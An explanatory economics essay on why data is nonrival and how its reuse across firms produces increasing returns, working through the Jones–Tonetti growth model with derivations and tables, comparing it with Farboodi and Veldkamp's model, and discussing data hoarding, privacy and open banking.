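# Data Nonrivalry and Increasing Returns to Data Reuse: The Jones–Tonetti and Farboodi–Veldkamp Models

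## Rival and nonrival goods, and how data differs from ideas

Data is nonrival, meaning that any number of people or firms can use it at once without leaving less for anyone. For example, a hospital can train a program to recognise skin cancer from photographs of its patients' moles, each labelled with the pathologist's diagnosis. A thousand other hospitals can train their own programs on the same photographs at the same time, and the first hospital still has every picture. The hospitals could not share a dermatologist in this way. The skin-cancer example comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2019), which uses it to pose a problem. A program trained on images from every patient in a country should help doctors more than one trained on a single hospital's images, but individual hospitals may not gain enough from selling their images for the pooling to happen.

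Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford's business school study how the ownership of data affects output, privacy and consumer welfare. They treat data as a factor of production, an input alongside labour. Maryam Farboodi of MIT and Laura Veldkamp of Columbia study what data is worth and how an economy behaves as data accumulates. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) treats data as information that improves a firm's forecasts. They estimate that US GDP in 2018 was understated by up to 6%, because customers get so many services in exchange for data instead of money.

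Both models have increasing returns in some form, meaning that doubling all inputs, including data, more than doubles output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these returns persist however large the economy grows. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's, they occur early on, when data is scarce, but diminishing returns dominate in the long run.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. It is excludable if the owner can keep others from using it, by law, contract or technology. The two properties are independent. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, the paper that brought nonrivalry to the centre of growth theory, Romer (1990) stresses that rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the legal system. A legislature can therefore change a good's excludability.

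| Good | Can many use it at once? | Can the owner keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| A kilogram of rice | No | Yes |
| An hour of an accountant's time | No | Yes |
| A patented recipe | Yes | Yes, by law, until the patent expires |
| A published census file | Yes | No, once anyone may copy it |
| An encrypted log of a car's journeys | Yes | Yes, by technology, while the key stays secret |

Rice and the accountant's hour are private goods, both rival and excludable. The census file is a public good, nonrival and nonexcludable. Goods can also be rival but nonexcludable. Romer's example is a space in a shopping-centre car park, which only one car can fill but which nobody finds worth guarding. The recipe and the driving log are nonrival but excludable, since their owners can turn other users away even though letting them in would use nothing up. If the log's owner publishes the key, the log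 becomes as open as the census file, but its nonrivalry does not change.

Sharing data can reduce its owner's profit without making the data rival. A delivery firm's record of road closures will guide a competitor's vans as well as its own, but the firm loses its advantage once the competitor has the record. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) calls this "competitiveness erosion" and proposes countering it with synthetic data deliberately made rival. Farboodi and Veldkamp include such a loss in their model, and for that reason call data "at least partially" nonrival.

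Another exception is contamination. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, argue that data is nonrival in principle but that overuse makes it rival in practice. Their clearest example is benchmark leakage. A set of test questions measures a model's ability only if the model has not trained on them, so one developer's careless use can spoil the questions for everyone. This exception is real but narrow, because it applies only to data whose value depends on being unseen.

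Lastly, data can be useless to outsiders. *Is Data Nonrivalrous?*, a critique of Jones and Tonetti published by the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, draws on interviews in which engineers and executives considered building a competitor to Facebook from exported Facebook data. The interviewers compared the task to rebuilding an office block from its furniture. The critique also cites the bankrupt casino group Caesars, whose customer-loyalty records assessors valued at nearly $1 billion, although another company would have struggled to fit them into its own scheme. These cases are good evidence that reuse can be worth little, but not that data is rival, since any number of companies could have used the casino's records without using them up. The critique goes too far in claiming that Jones and Tonetti's equations become undefined if outside data is useless. A firm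 in their model that learns nothing from others still learns from its own customers, so its output stays positive.

### Ideas, data and model weights

Patented recipes and driving logs are both nonrival and excludable, but Jones and Tonetti classify them differently. They define information as any economic good that can be written entirely as a string of bits. An idea is information that gives instructions for making something, and data is all other information. In their shorthand, an idea is a production function, a rule for turning inputs into output, while data is one of the inputs.

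Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, retells one of Romer's favourite examples of an idea, oral rehydration therapy. Salts, minerals and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, save children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea, and the idea is those proportions. A year of hourly heart-rate readings from a thousand people may be useful to a researcher, but it contains no such instructions.

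Self-driving cars involve both data and ideas. The developer collects data by recording the readings from a car's cameras and other sensors, along with an expert driver's responses. Software then uses this data to estimate a very large number of parameters for predicting the expert's action from the sensor readings. The finished program, which turns a new camera image into a steering decision, is an idea.

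On this account, a trained model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, count as ideas. A computer can follow them as instructions, and they amount to the forecasting rule itself, even though they look like data because they are billions of numbers that no person could read that way. Weights remain ideas when another team uses them as the starting point for a new model, because Jones and Tonetti allow ideas to contain other ideas. Like data, weights are easy to keep from others, since an engineer who changes jobs takes along the general method but not the weights.

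Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the file at trivial cost, but each running copy needs its own processors, which are rival goods. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* notes that developers commonly use tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, while one running copy needs only a few dozen.

*Data and the Aggregate Economy* (Veldkamp and Chung 2024), a survey of the field, lists further differences between data and technology. Technology leaks when workers take what they know to new employers, but no one can memorize a large dataset. Patents protect inventions but not data. Inventing takes deliberate, costly effort, whereas data is mostly a by-product of selling things, so firms need no special reward for producing it.

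That last claim holds for sales records but much less well for the data that AI developers now buy. Jones and Tonetti themselves note that Waymo, the self-driving car company, built artificial towns to collect driving data, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas document AI laboratories paying experts to write new material. Somebody must recover the cost of producing such data, as with an invention.

Researchers also disagree about how easy data is to sell. Veldkamp and Chung think it is easy because a seller can describe a dataset, for example by its number of customers and clicks, without revealing its contents. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think it is hard because a buyer cannot judge the data's quality without seeing it, and a buyer who sees it can copy it. Both can be right, since a description can convey a dataset's size and source but not whether its labels are correct.

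### Romer's replication argument

Nonrivalry leads to increasing returns. A firm that wants to double its output can build a second factory with identical machines, materials and staff. It does not have to invent the product again, because both factories can use the same design. Doubling the rival inputs alone therefore doubles output, and if the firm also improves the design, output more than doubles.

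Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has "2 trillion megabytes", evidently a slip for bytes.) A second factory and another 100 workers would double output to 4 million megabytes. If the firm had also spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would have produced 6 million megabytes. Doubling all the inputs, including design time, would therefore triple output.

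Jones and Tonetti put data where Romer put the design. Write output as F(D, X), where D is data and X stands for all the rival inputs together. For any multiple λ greater than one:

- F(D, λX) = λF(D, X), constant returns to the rival inputs;
- F(λD, λX) > λF(D, X), increasing returns to data and the rival inputs together.

A firm may be unable to copy everything, because star chemists and good sites are scarce. Romer argues that this scarcity limits how far the firm can expand but does not change the shape of the production function. The chemists and sites belong in X, and if the firm *could* double them along with everything else in X, output would double.

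The simplest version in Jones and Tonetti's paper has labour as the only rival input:

output = D^η × L

L is labour, and η, the importance of data, is the percentage rise in a firm's output from one percent more data. Jones and Tonetti (2020) take η = 0.06 as their main case in slides presenting the paper. A firm that starts with D = 1 and L = 1 has an output of 1.

| Change | Calculation | Output |
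|---|---|---|
| Double labour | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Double data | 2^0.06 × 1 | about 1.04 |
| Double both | 2^0.06 × 2 | about 2.08 |

Doubling the data adds only an extra 0.08, but even with a small η, output would be much lower if many factories could not share the same data. If data were rival, factories would have to divide it among themselves as they divide a fleet of lorries. Two factories with half the data each would produce 2 × 0.5^0.06, or about 1.92 times the output of one factory with all the data, instead of 2 times. A thousand factories with a thousandth of the data each would produce about 661 times the output of that one factory, about a third less than the 1,000 times they would produce by sharing all the data.

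In the same formula, returns to data *alone* diminish. With labour fixed at 1, a second unit of data adds about 0.042 to output, and the 101st adds less than 0.001. A thousandfold increase in data with no more labour raises output by only about half. But returns to all inputs *together* increase for every value of η above zero. A finding that the millionth training image barely helped therefore doesn't contradict the replication argument, which concerns returns to all inputs together.

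Jones and Tonetti's formula has diminishing returns to data, although Farboodi and Veldkamp criticize models like it for missing the tension between diminishing and increasing returns. The formula puts no ceiling on output, so enough data can raise it past any level, whereas gains from better forecasts stop at zero error. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this difference and suspect, but do not prove, that their main results would hold with a ceiling.

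Nonrivalry also enters Jones and Tonetti's model at two points, which they explain in a short summary for general readers. Any number of hospitals can run the same trained program, and any number of firms can train programs on the same data. The formula D^η × L describes the first kind of nonrivalry, within a single firm. In an appendix, Jones and Tonetti remove this first kind by giving each firm constant returns to data and labour together. Long-run growth in income per person is unchanged, because the reuse of data across firms is enough to sustain it.

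### Why perfect competition fails

In a perfectly competitive market, every firm takes prices as given and pays each input its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit brings. A firm that uses a nonrival input doesn't produce enough to pay every input this way. In the formula above, one more worker adds D^η, so paying each of the L workers that amount takes the firm's entire output, D^η × L. Paying for each unit of data at its marginal product would take another 6%, for a total of 106% of output. Either data earns nothing, and nobody will spend money gathering it, or some other input must be paid less than its marginal product. Romer concluded that growth theory needed firms with some power over their prices, which can charge more than the cost of the last unit and so recover the cost of the design.

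Boldrin and Levine dispute this in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*. They argue that the history of innovation is best understood through perfect competition, and that the monopolies states grant to innovators are neither natural nor socially useful. Their argument depends largely on how fast copies spread. Where copying takes time or equipment, the early copies are scarce and sell for a price even in a competitive market, and that price can pay the innovator. The argument is close to its weakest for digital data, because a buyer can duplicate a file in seconds.

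Jones and Tonetti first hoped to include a competitive industry of data resellers in their model, but found that they could not, because a reseller who can buy and sell a record at the going price will buy it once and sell it without limit. Planned sales are therefore infinite at any price above zero, while at a price of zero nobody with a reason to hold data back will supply it.

Jones and Tonetti assume a single data reseller that anyone could displace at almost no cost, and that threat keeps its profit at zero. The reseller buys each record once and sells it to many firms, so each firm pays the price it paid divided by the number of firms. If a record costs the reseller a dollar and a thousand firms want it, each pays a tenth of a cent.

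Farboodi and Veldkamp assume a competitive market and treat data as partly rival, so a firm that sells data loses a fraction of it. This loss represents lost market power, privacy rules or transaction costs. They point out that without it, every firm would sell all of its data to every other firm, which firms don't do.

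## How reuse across firms produces increasing returns

The formula D^η × L gives one firm's output for a given amount of data, but it doesn't include where the data comes from. Jones and Tonetti add this in a model simple enough to derive in full. Customers generate data as they use a product, and a firm can learn from its own customers and from other firms' customers. Their running example is self-driving cars. Data from each mile driven in a Tesla makes later Tesla trips safer, and data from Waymo's or Uber's cars could do the same if Tesla had it.

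### Deriving the simple model

Suppose an economy has N firms of equal size, each making its own variety of product. Write q for the output of one firm and Y for total output, measured by what all the varieties together are worth to consumers:

Y = N^(σ/(σ−1)) × q

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily consumers swap one variety for another. With σ = 4, the value in Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, one unit each of 100 varieties is worth as much as 100^(4/3), or about 464, units of a single variety. Economists call this effect love of variety, and it would make total output rise with N even if data were useless.

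The economy's L workers divide evenly among the firms, so each firm has ν = L/N of them and produces:

q = D^η × ν

Each unit that consumers buy generates one unit of data, so a firm's own customers generate q units. The firm uses a fraction x of them. All the firms together generate Nq units, and each firm can use a fraction x̃ of that pool. The weight α measures how much a firm's own data matters to it, and 1−α is the weight on the pool. The data a firm uses is then:

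D = αxq + (1−α)x̃Nq = [αx + (1−α)x̃N] × q

The N appears inside the brackets because data is nonrival across firms, so every firm uses the whole pool. If data were rival, the N firms would have to divide the pool, each would get x̃q units, and the N would cancel out.

Call the expression in brackets M, the units of data a firm uses for each unit it sells. Putting D = Mq into the production formula leaves q on both sides:

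q = (Mq)^η × ν

Dividing both sides by q^η gives q^(1−η) = M^η × ν, and so:

q = (M^η × ν)^(1/(1−η))

To get total output, multiply by N^(σ/(σ−1)). To get output per person, y, divide by the number of workers, L = νN. This removes one power of N and one power of ν, leaving:

y = N^(1/(σ−1)) × ([αx + (1−α)x̃N] × ν)^(η/(1−η))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| y | Output per person | |
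| N | Number of firms, and so of varieties | 100 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between varieties | 4 |
| η | Importance of data | 0.06 |
| α | Weight on a firm's own data | 1/2 |
| x | Fraction of its own data that a firm uses | 1 |
| x̃ | Shared fraction | varies |
| ν | Workers per firm | the same throughout |

N appears in the formula once because of love of variety, as in older growth models, and a second time only if x̃ is above zero.

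### The data multiplier

The exponent 1/(1−η) comes from the data feedback loop, in which more data improves the product, which raises sales, which generate more data. Suppose that every firm hires 1% more workers. Each firm makes and sells 1% more, and so collects 1% more data. With η = 0.06, the extra data raises output by a further 0.06%. Those extra sales bring in 0.06% more data, which raises output by another 0.0036%, and so on. The total rise, as a multiple of the original 1%, is:

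1 + η + η² + η³ + … = 1/(1−η)

At η = 0.06 this is about 1.064. Doubling every firm's workforce therefore multiplies each firm's output by 2^1.064, or about 2.09. In the single-firm formula, doubling labour alone exactly doubled output because the data stayed fixed.

The loop is weak at this value of η but much stronger at higher values. At η = 0.5 the multiplier is 2. At η = 1 each round of extra output is as large as the last, so the sum has no limit and the economy becomes infinitely rich. Jones and Tonetti therefore require η to be below 1. They explain in a 2018 draft that when firms compete in a market, η must be below the stricter limit of 1/σ, which is 0.25 in the example. A firm has to cut its price to sell more, and these cuts must slow its growth by more than the extra data speeds it up. Otherwise the firm would never stop growing.

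### The first units shared matter most

The number of firms and the workers per firm don't depend on the shared fraction, so we can compare different amounts of sharing using only M^(η/(1−η)), which is M^0.0638 here. M is 0.5 without sharing and 0.5 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5 with full sharing. Full sharing therefore multiplies M by 101 and M^0.0638 by 101^0.0638, or about 1.34.

| Shared fraction x̃ | M | Output per person, relative to no sharing |
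|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.05 |
| 13% | 7 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 25.5 | 1.29 |
| 100% | 50.5 | 1.34 |

Full sharing raises output per person by about 34%. Very little of this comes from the feedback loop, because 101 times as much data would raise output by about 32% even if the extra sales generated no data.

In Jones and Tonetti's full numerical example, firms that own their data share 13% of it, which raises output per person by about 18%, more than half the gain from sharing everything. The first data shared raise output most because they add to a small base. One percent of the data from each of 100 firms equals one firm's entire data, so sharing 1% doubles M. Each doubling of M adds about 4.5% to output, but each takes more sharing than the last, so going from 50% to 100% adds roughly as much, in proportion, as going from nothing to 1%. Going from no sharing to a little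 therefore raises output far more than going from a lot to everything, for any small η.

The formula also gives the effect of splitting a fixed workforce L among more firms, since M × ν equals [αx/N + (1−α)x̃] × L. If no firm shares data, doubling the number of firms halves M × ν, because each firm learns from half as many customers. If all firms share everything, the split changes almost nothing. Firms could also pool data by merging, and Jones and Tonetti note that firms in their model would like to merge into a single economy-wide firm.

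### From a larger economy to faster growth

So far N has stayed at 100. Jones and Tonetti's simple model holds the number of workers per firm constant as N rises, so more firms means a larger population. The resulting gain in output per person is the scale effect. If the population doubles and N rises from 100 to 200, output per person rises by 26% through love of variety alone (2^(1/3) = 1.26). With full sharing, it rises by another 4.5%, because every firm now learns from twice as many others. Without sharing, this second gain is absent because each firm still learns from the same number of customers.

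In the full model, the number of firms is no longer fixed. Anyone can start a firm by paying a fixed number of workers to design a new variety, and the population grows at a steady rate. Because the cost of entry is a fixed amount of labour, the number of firms grows in proportion to the population, and the typical firm employs the same number of people in a large economy as in a small one. The shared fraction also stops being a given number, and firms, consumers or the government choose it, depending on who controls the data. Output per person in the long run is then proportional to population raised to a power:

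| | No sharing | Some sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on population | 1/(σ−1) | 1/(σ−1) + η/(1−η) |
| Value with σ = 4 and η = 0.06 | 0.333 | 0.397 |
| Growth in output per person, with population growing 2% a year | 0.67% a year | 0.79% a year |

The 2% is a compromise between population growth in advanced economies, about 1% a year, and growth in the number of people doing research, about 4%. Jones and Tonetti concede that both growth rates in the table are lower than those of real advanced economies, and attribute this to leaving out quality improvements in existing products. The two rates differ by about 0.13 percentage points a year, which would make the economy with sharing about 14% richer after a century, on top of any difference at the start. Policies in this family of models normally change the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, so this effect is unusual.

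If firms share any fixed fraction of their data above zero, growth eventually reaches the same rate, 0.79%, because once N is large enough, (1−α)x̃N is much larger than αx and M grows in proportion to the number of firms. With a tiny fraction, this takes a very long time. If firms shared one part in 100,000, an economy with 100 firms would have almost exactly the same M as one with no sharing. The increase from 0.67% to 0.79% therefore applies only in the very long run, and the levels in the earlier table matter more over any period a policymaker would consider.

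It does matter whether the number of firms using each firm's data grows with the economy. Jones and Tonetti compare selling data to ten other firms with selling it to a quarter of all firms. The table applies the simple formula to both cases, assuming firms sell all their data to these buyers, and gives the gain in output per person over no sharing.

| Number of firms | Each firm sells to ten others | Each firm sells to a quarter of all firms |
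|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 65% |

If each firm buys data from ten others, it learns from eleven firms' customers, including its own, whether the economy has 100 firms or 10,000. Since firms do not get larger either, each firm's data stops growing, so buying from ten firms gives a one-off gain and leaves long-run growth at 0.67%. If each firm instead buys from a quarter of all firms, it buys from 25 in the smaller economy and 2,500 in the larger one, so the gain keeps rising as the number of firms grows.

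The result holds even if firms grow with the population. Suppose the number of firms grows with the square root of the population, so that a fourfold rise in population doubles both the number of firms and the size of each. Before any feedback, each firm's intake of data doubles without sharing but quadruples with it, because the shared pool reflects everyone's purchases, however many firms there are.

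*The Nexus between Dataization and Technological Progress in General Equilibrium of Macroeconomics* (2025) adopts the exponent η to link technology to data and finds that returns to scale are always higher when data enters production. The model assumes that data comes from the economy's total output and feeds a single technology. Because this builds in economy-wide reuse, the result does not cover the case where firms keep their data to themselves.

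### Separating the two kinds of nonrivalry

The extra growth could come from reusing a trained program within a firm or from reusing data across firms. Jones and Tonetti separate these two sources in their online appendix by changing the production function.

The version with constant returns to data and labour together treats the trained program as if it were rival:

q = D^η × ν^(1−η)

Firms can still use one another's data, so D = Mq as before. Substituting and solving for q gives q = M^(η/(1−η)) × ν. The exponent on ν is now 1 instead of the main model's 1/(1−η), so a larger firm no longer produces more output per worker. This doesn't affect long-run growth, because workers per firm stay constant as the economy grows. M contains N and keeps growing, and its exponent is unchanged, so long-run growth is still 0.79%.

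The reverse case is a ban on sharing in the main model. Each firm can still run its program in any number of cars but cannot learn from other firms' customers, and growth falls to 0.67%. Together, the two cases show that the extra growth comes from firms reusing one another's data.

Another version in the appendix by Jones and Tonetti changes how a firm combines its own data with everyone else's. In the main model the two are perfect substitutes, so a firm can make up for a lack of one with more of the other. The alternative multiplies them (economists call this a Cobb-Douglas form):

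D = (xq)^α × (x̃Nq)^(1−α)

Now a firm needs both its own data and other firms' data. If x̃ is zero, D is zero and the firm produces nothing. The exponent on population becomes 1/(σ−1) + (1−α)η/(1−η), so with α = 1/2 sharing adds only half as much to growth as before, and the long-run rate is 0.73%. Jones and Tonetti like this version because its results depend explicitly on 1−α, the weight on other firms' data. In the main model α drops out of the growth rate, because a firm's own data eventually becomes negligible relative to the pool, whatever its weight. Both versions therefore have a scale effect, but its size depends on how well other firms' data can substitute for a firm's own.

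### The assumptions behind the result

Policy writers still rely on this model, so its assumptions matter outside academic economics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the clearest statement of why the assignment of data rights affects welfare, and applies it to India's data protection law.

The most important assumption in the Jones–Tonetti model is that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm. Jones and Tonetti say that this makes the model a better fit for a single industry, such as radiology or autonomous cars, than for a whole economy, and that their numbers are not a formal calibration. The assumption greatly affects the size of the gain. With about 100,000 firms, the number of varieties in their full numerical example, the simple formula implies that full sharing more than doubles output per person, while with ten firms it gives a gain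 of 17%. Ten carmakers could plausibly learn from one another's driving records, but it is much less plausible that a carmaker would learn as much from a dairy's sales as from another carmaker's trips.

Even within an industry, data can overlap. Jones and Tonetti simplify the algebra by assuming that the shared pool grows in direct proportion to the number of firms. But if 100 firms have all filmed the same motorways, the hundredth firm's film adds little. If the useful pool grew with the square root of the number of firms instead, the gain from full sharing in the 100-firm example would fall from 34% to 17%, and long-run growth would fall from 0.79% to 0.73%. Jones and Tonetti cite evidence from Amazon that sales forecasts for a product category barely improved as the category gained products, which suggests that such overlap, or irrelevant data, is common.

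Data also lasts only one period in the model, and it improves output in the same period in which customers generate it. Both assumptions simplify the algebra, and relaxing them would barely change the growth result. If a fixed fraction of old data survived each year, a firm's stock would settle at a constant multiple of its yearly intake when the economy grows steadily, so the exponents on population would stay the same. However, the one-period assumption hides an effect on competition, because an incumbent with ten years of records has no advantage over a newcomer if last year's records are worthless.

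Finally, in the model, data is a free by-product of sales, so sharing it cannot discourage anyone from collecting it. In practice it might, and Jones and Tonetti list a weaker incentive to collect data among the possible drawbacks of forced sharing. If data costs money to gather, a rule that raises x̃ may also reduce the amount of data there is to share, and the 34% would overstate the gain. We can't tell from the example by how much, because nobody in it decides how much data to collect.

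The growth result also depends on D^η increasing without bound. Jones and Tonetti suspect that their main results would hold with bounded returns, but this applies to the level of income, not its growth. Veldkamp and Chung point out that if data only improves forecasts, growth driven by data eventually stops.

### If other firms' data is useless

The formula now allows a direct check on the Center for Growth and Opportunity's claim that the model becomes undefined if outside data is useless. Setting the contribution of other firms to zero leaves:

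y = N^(1/(σ−1)) × (αxν)^(η/(1−η))

This is positive as long as a firm can use some of its own data. It is the "no sharing" row of the earlier table, and Jones and Tonetti solve the full model for this case in their appendix, where they study a ban on data sales. Output falls to zero only if x is also zero, meaning the firm has no data at all, and even then the function is defined. In the Cobb-Douglas version, zero useful data from others would bring output to zero, but that version assumes that a firm cannot do without other firms' data, which is the opposite of the critique's premise.

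The critique is stronger on specificity, the idea that an asset can be worth much more inside one company than outside it. The weight α can represent this. If α is 0.99, a unit of another firm's data is worth about a hundredth of a unit of a firm's own, and full sharing in the 100-firm example raises output per person by about 4.6% instead of 34%. If α is exactly 1, sharing adds nothing, and a policy promoting it would have drawbacks but no benefit. The case for wide sharing thus depends on the kind of data. Scans of the same organ from different hospitals probably have a lot in common, while the loyalty records of different casinos may not.

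The Center for Growth and Opportunity also cites IBM's review of surveys on technology projects, which found that 25% fail outright, 20 to 25% show no return on investment and the rest need massive reworking. It concludes that many companies cannot even use their own data. These figures cover technology projects in general, so they are weak evidence about shared data. They do suggest that adapting to outside data has a cost, which Jones and Tonetti leave out because firms in their model benefit from any data as soon as they have it. If that cost is a fixed sum for each firm, small firms may decline outside data even when its price is close to zero.

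### Whether large countries should be richer

If output per person rises with population, China should be richer per person than Luxembourg. If one country had 1,000 times the population of another and neither ideas nor data crossed the border, love of variety would make the larger country's output per person ten times as high (1000^(1/3) = 10). Data sharing within each country would multiply that gap by about 1.55.

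Nothing like this tenfold gap exists. Jones and Tonetti point out that growth theorists do not expect Luxembourg and Hong Kong to be much poorer than Germany and China, because ideas eventually spread between countries. The population that matters is therefore the combined population of all connected countries.

Data may not spread as ideas do, because firms can more easily keep it to themselves. A country's firms could then have a lasting advantage from the records of a large home market. Jones and Tonetti offer this as an open question and quote Kai-Fu Lee, who argued in 2018 that China's far larger supply of data would give it an edge in AI. Veldkamp and Chung likewise think that the increasing returns from nonrival data may favour larger economies. The 2019 draft of their survey also reports Goldfarb and Trefler's (2018) argument that economies of scale in data could give governments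 a reason for strategic trade policy.

At η = 0.06 the advantage would be modest. A country with ten times the population would gain about 16% in output per person from its data (10^0.0638), and only if its firms shared data at home and none of it went abroad. Multinational companies that pool records from all their markets already weaken the link between a country's size and the data its firms can use. Jones and Tonetti's formula also depends on the product x̃N, not N alone, so a country with a quarter as many firms can match a larger country's data if its firms share four times the fraction. Governments can influence that fraction. Jones and Tonetti mention a government that encourages state-owned enterprises to share data with one another, and one that gives less weight to privacy and so brings about more data sales. Output would be higher in the second case, but people might be worse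 off.

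## Why firms withhold data from one another

In Jones and Tonetti's full numerical example, firms that own their data share 13% of it, while a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who aims only to make people as well off as possible, would have them share 56%. Economists use the planner's choices as a benchmark, and data hoarding means that the fraction firms share, x̃, is below the planner's. The planner also withholds 44% of the data to protect people's privacy, so withholding data isn't necessarily hoarding.

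### What a firm gains and risks by selling

A firm that owns the data about its product decides how many workers to hire, how much outside data to buy, and what fractions of its own data to use and to sell. It uses all of its own data (x = 1), because using another record raises output at no cost to the firm, while its customers bear the loss of privacy. That loss doesn't reduce the firm's sales, because Jones and Tonetti assume, to simplify the algebra, that people buy no more from firms that respect their privacy.

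Selling data brings in money but helps competitors. The more they know about a firm, the more likely one of them is to take over its product, which is the model's version of creative destruction. The yearly rate of takeover is:

δ = (δ0/2) × x̃²

δ0 measures how strongly selling data raises a firm's risk of takeover. At the baseline of 0.4, a firm that sold all its data would face a 20% yearly rate of takeover and could expect to last five years. Because the formula squares x̃, selling a little data adds almost no risk, and a firm that sells 13% faces a yearly risk of only 0.33%. Farboodi and Veldkamp model a similar concern as a guaranteed loss on every record sold.

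Firms sell through the data reseller described earlier, which Jones and Tonetti call the data intermediary. It combines the records it buys into one bundle and sells that bundle to all N firms. Because the intermediary makes no profit, each firm pays 1/N of the intermediary's purchase price for each record. Each firm buys the records sold by all N firms, so it spends exactly as much on data as it earns from data. With 100 firms, each firm sells 13% of its own records and uses the proceeds to buy as many records as 13 firms generate.

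The intermediary's price reflects the use that all N firms make of a record, so firms don't hoard data for lack of payment from most users. Restricting supply to raise the price isn't the main reason either. The elasticity ε, which measures how easily one firm's data replaces another's, is 50 in the example, so each firm has little power over the price. The shared fraction would still round to 13% if data were perfectly interchangeable.

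The table shows what one firm would gain and lose by selling a different fraction of its data while all the others sell 13%. It holds the firm's workforce and product sales fixed. Income is what remains after wages and data purchases.

| Fraction sold | Yearly income (1 = income at 13%) | Yearly risk of takeover | Value of the firm, in years of income at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 31 |
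| 13% | 1.00 | 0.3% | 35 |
| 56% | 1.78 | 6.4% | 20 |
| 100% | 2.53 | 20% | 11 |

Selling all its data would multiply the firm's income by two and a half, but the owners would probably not receive that income for long, so the firm would be worth about a third as much.

### Where the 13% comes from

The online appendix by Jones and Tonetti derives the firm's choice by comparing a small gain with a small loss. Suppose the firm sells 1% more data. Its yearly income rises by Γ% of its profit π, where Γ measures how much data sales matter relative to profit. The yearly risk of takeover rises by 1% of δ0x̃², and the firm loses that fraction of its value V. At the best x̃ the two are equal:

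Γ × π = δ0x̃² × V

The firm's value is V = π/(ρ + δ), where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, 2.5% a year. (The interest rate is higher than ρ, but growth in profits offsets the difference.) Substituting for V and δ and solving for x̃ gives:

x̃ = √(2Γρ / ((2 − Γ)δ0)), where Γ = η(σ − 1) / (ε/(ε − 1) − ση)

With η = 0.06, σ = 4 and ε = 50, Γ is 0.18/(1.020 − 0.24), or about 0.231. Then:

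x̃ = √(2 × 0.231 × 0.025 / (1.769 × 0.4)) = √0.0163, or about 0.13

Putting this x̃ back into the formula for risk gives δ = Γρ/(2 − Γ), which does not depend on δ0. The firm therefore sells data until its yearly risk of takeover reaches 0.33%, unless it runs out of data first. A firm in a more dangerous market reaches that level of risk after selling less data.

Jones and Tonetti assume, without offering evidence, that the risk rises with the square of x̃, and the result depends heavily on this. If the risk rose linearly to the same 20%, the same reasoning would give a shared fraction of under 4%. A linear rise may be more realistic where rivals can learn most of what they want to know from a small sample.

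### Why the planner doesn't count the risk

The planner's choice, when the number of firms is large, is:

x̃ = √(η / ((1 − η)κ̃))

The parameter κ̃ is the weight people put on privacy. At the baseline of 0.2, having all their data shared with all firms is as bad for them as losing 10% of their consumption. Privacy is the main cost in the planner's formula, but the firm's formula leaves out κ̃. The main cost in the firm's formula is the one represented by δ0, which does not appear in the planner's.

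The planner leaves out δ0 because a takeover in this model changes only who owns the product. People can still buy it, and it is made with the same data and labour. In the table above, selling 56% instead of 13% cuts the firm's value from 35 years of income to 20, mainly because a newcomer may take over the product. This transfer matters a great deal to the owners but is not a loss to society as a whole.

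Jones and Tonetti leave out two ways a takeover can affect society. If a failing firm's staff scatter and take useful knowledge with them, society bears part of the loss, and the planner should share less than 56% of the data. If newcomers win because their products are better, society gains and the planner should share more.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people start more firms, not fewer, when rivals can take firms over more easily. New firms receive the products that change hands, and this reward outweighs the shorter life of each firm. The result depends on who gets the products, and Jones and Tonetti note that they could have given them to existing firms instead.

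Even strong concern for privacy can't easily justify firms sharing only 13% of their data. The planner would choose so little sharing only if κ̃, the weight on privacy, were about 3.9, which would make full sharing as bad as losing 86% of consumption. At 0.99, the highest value Jones and Tonetti test, the planner still shares 25%.

### When firms sell too much

As sharing becomes less dangerous, firms sell more, and eventually they pass the planner's 56%.

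| δ0 | Yearly risk if the firm sold everything | Fraction the firm sells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 36% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 81% |
| 0.0065 or less | 0.33% or less | 100% |

Firms hoard data when δ0 is above about 0.02. Below that, they oversell it because they ignore their customers' privacy and have little to fear from rivals. The threshold is proportional to κ̃. If people cared about privacy as much as κ̃ = 0.99 implies, firms would oversell even at δ0 = 0.1.

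Whether firms hoard therefore depends on whether selling all their data would raise the yearly risk of takeover by more than about one percentage point. Jones and Tonetti assume 20 points and say this is one of the parameters they are least sure of. If the figure were lower, the loss from hoarding would be smaller, and at a low enough figure it would disappear. In the 100-firm example from the previous section, raising the shared fraction from 13% to the planner's 56% would increase output per person by just under 10%. If δ0 were 0.1 and firms already shared 26%, the gain would be about 5%.

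### Whether sharing data exposes firms to rivals

Banking offers the best evidence that it does. Open banking rules let customers have their bank share their account data with other companies, such as budgeting or lending apps. Ma's *Open Banking and Competition in Banks and Fintech* compared the same app in countries where it had permission to use bank data and countries where it did not. Permission raised downloads by 17.4% and revenue by 19.5%. Apps that relied heavily on data gained more than others, as did startups.

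Ma also found that banks whose services most resembled those of the new apps lost loans, deposits and income. But these banks raised fees relative to their business and cut costs, so their profitability barely changed. The apps' gains overstate the effect of data alone, because open banking also makes it easier to switch provider.

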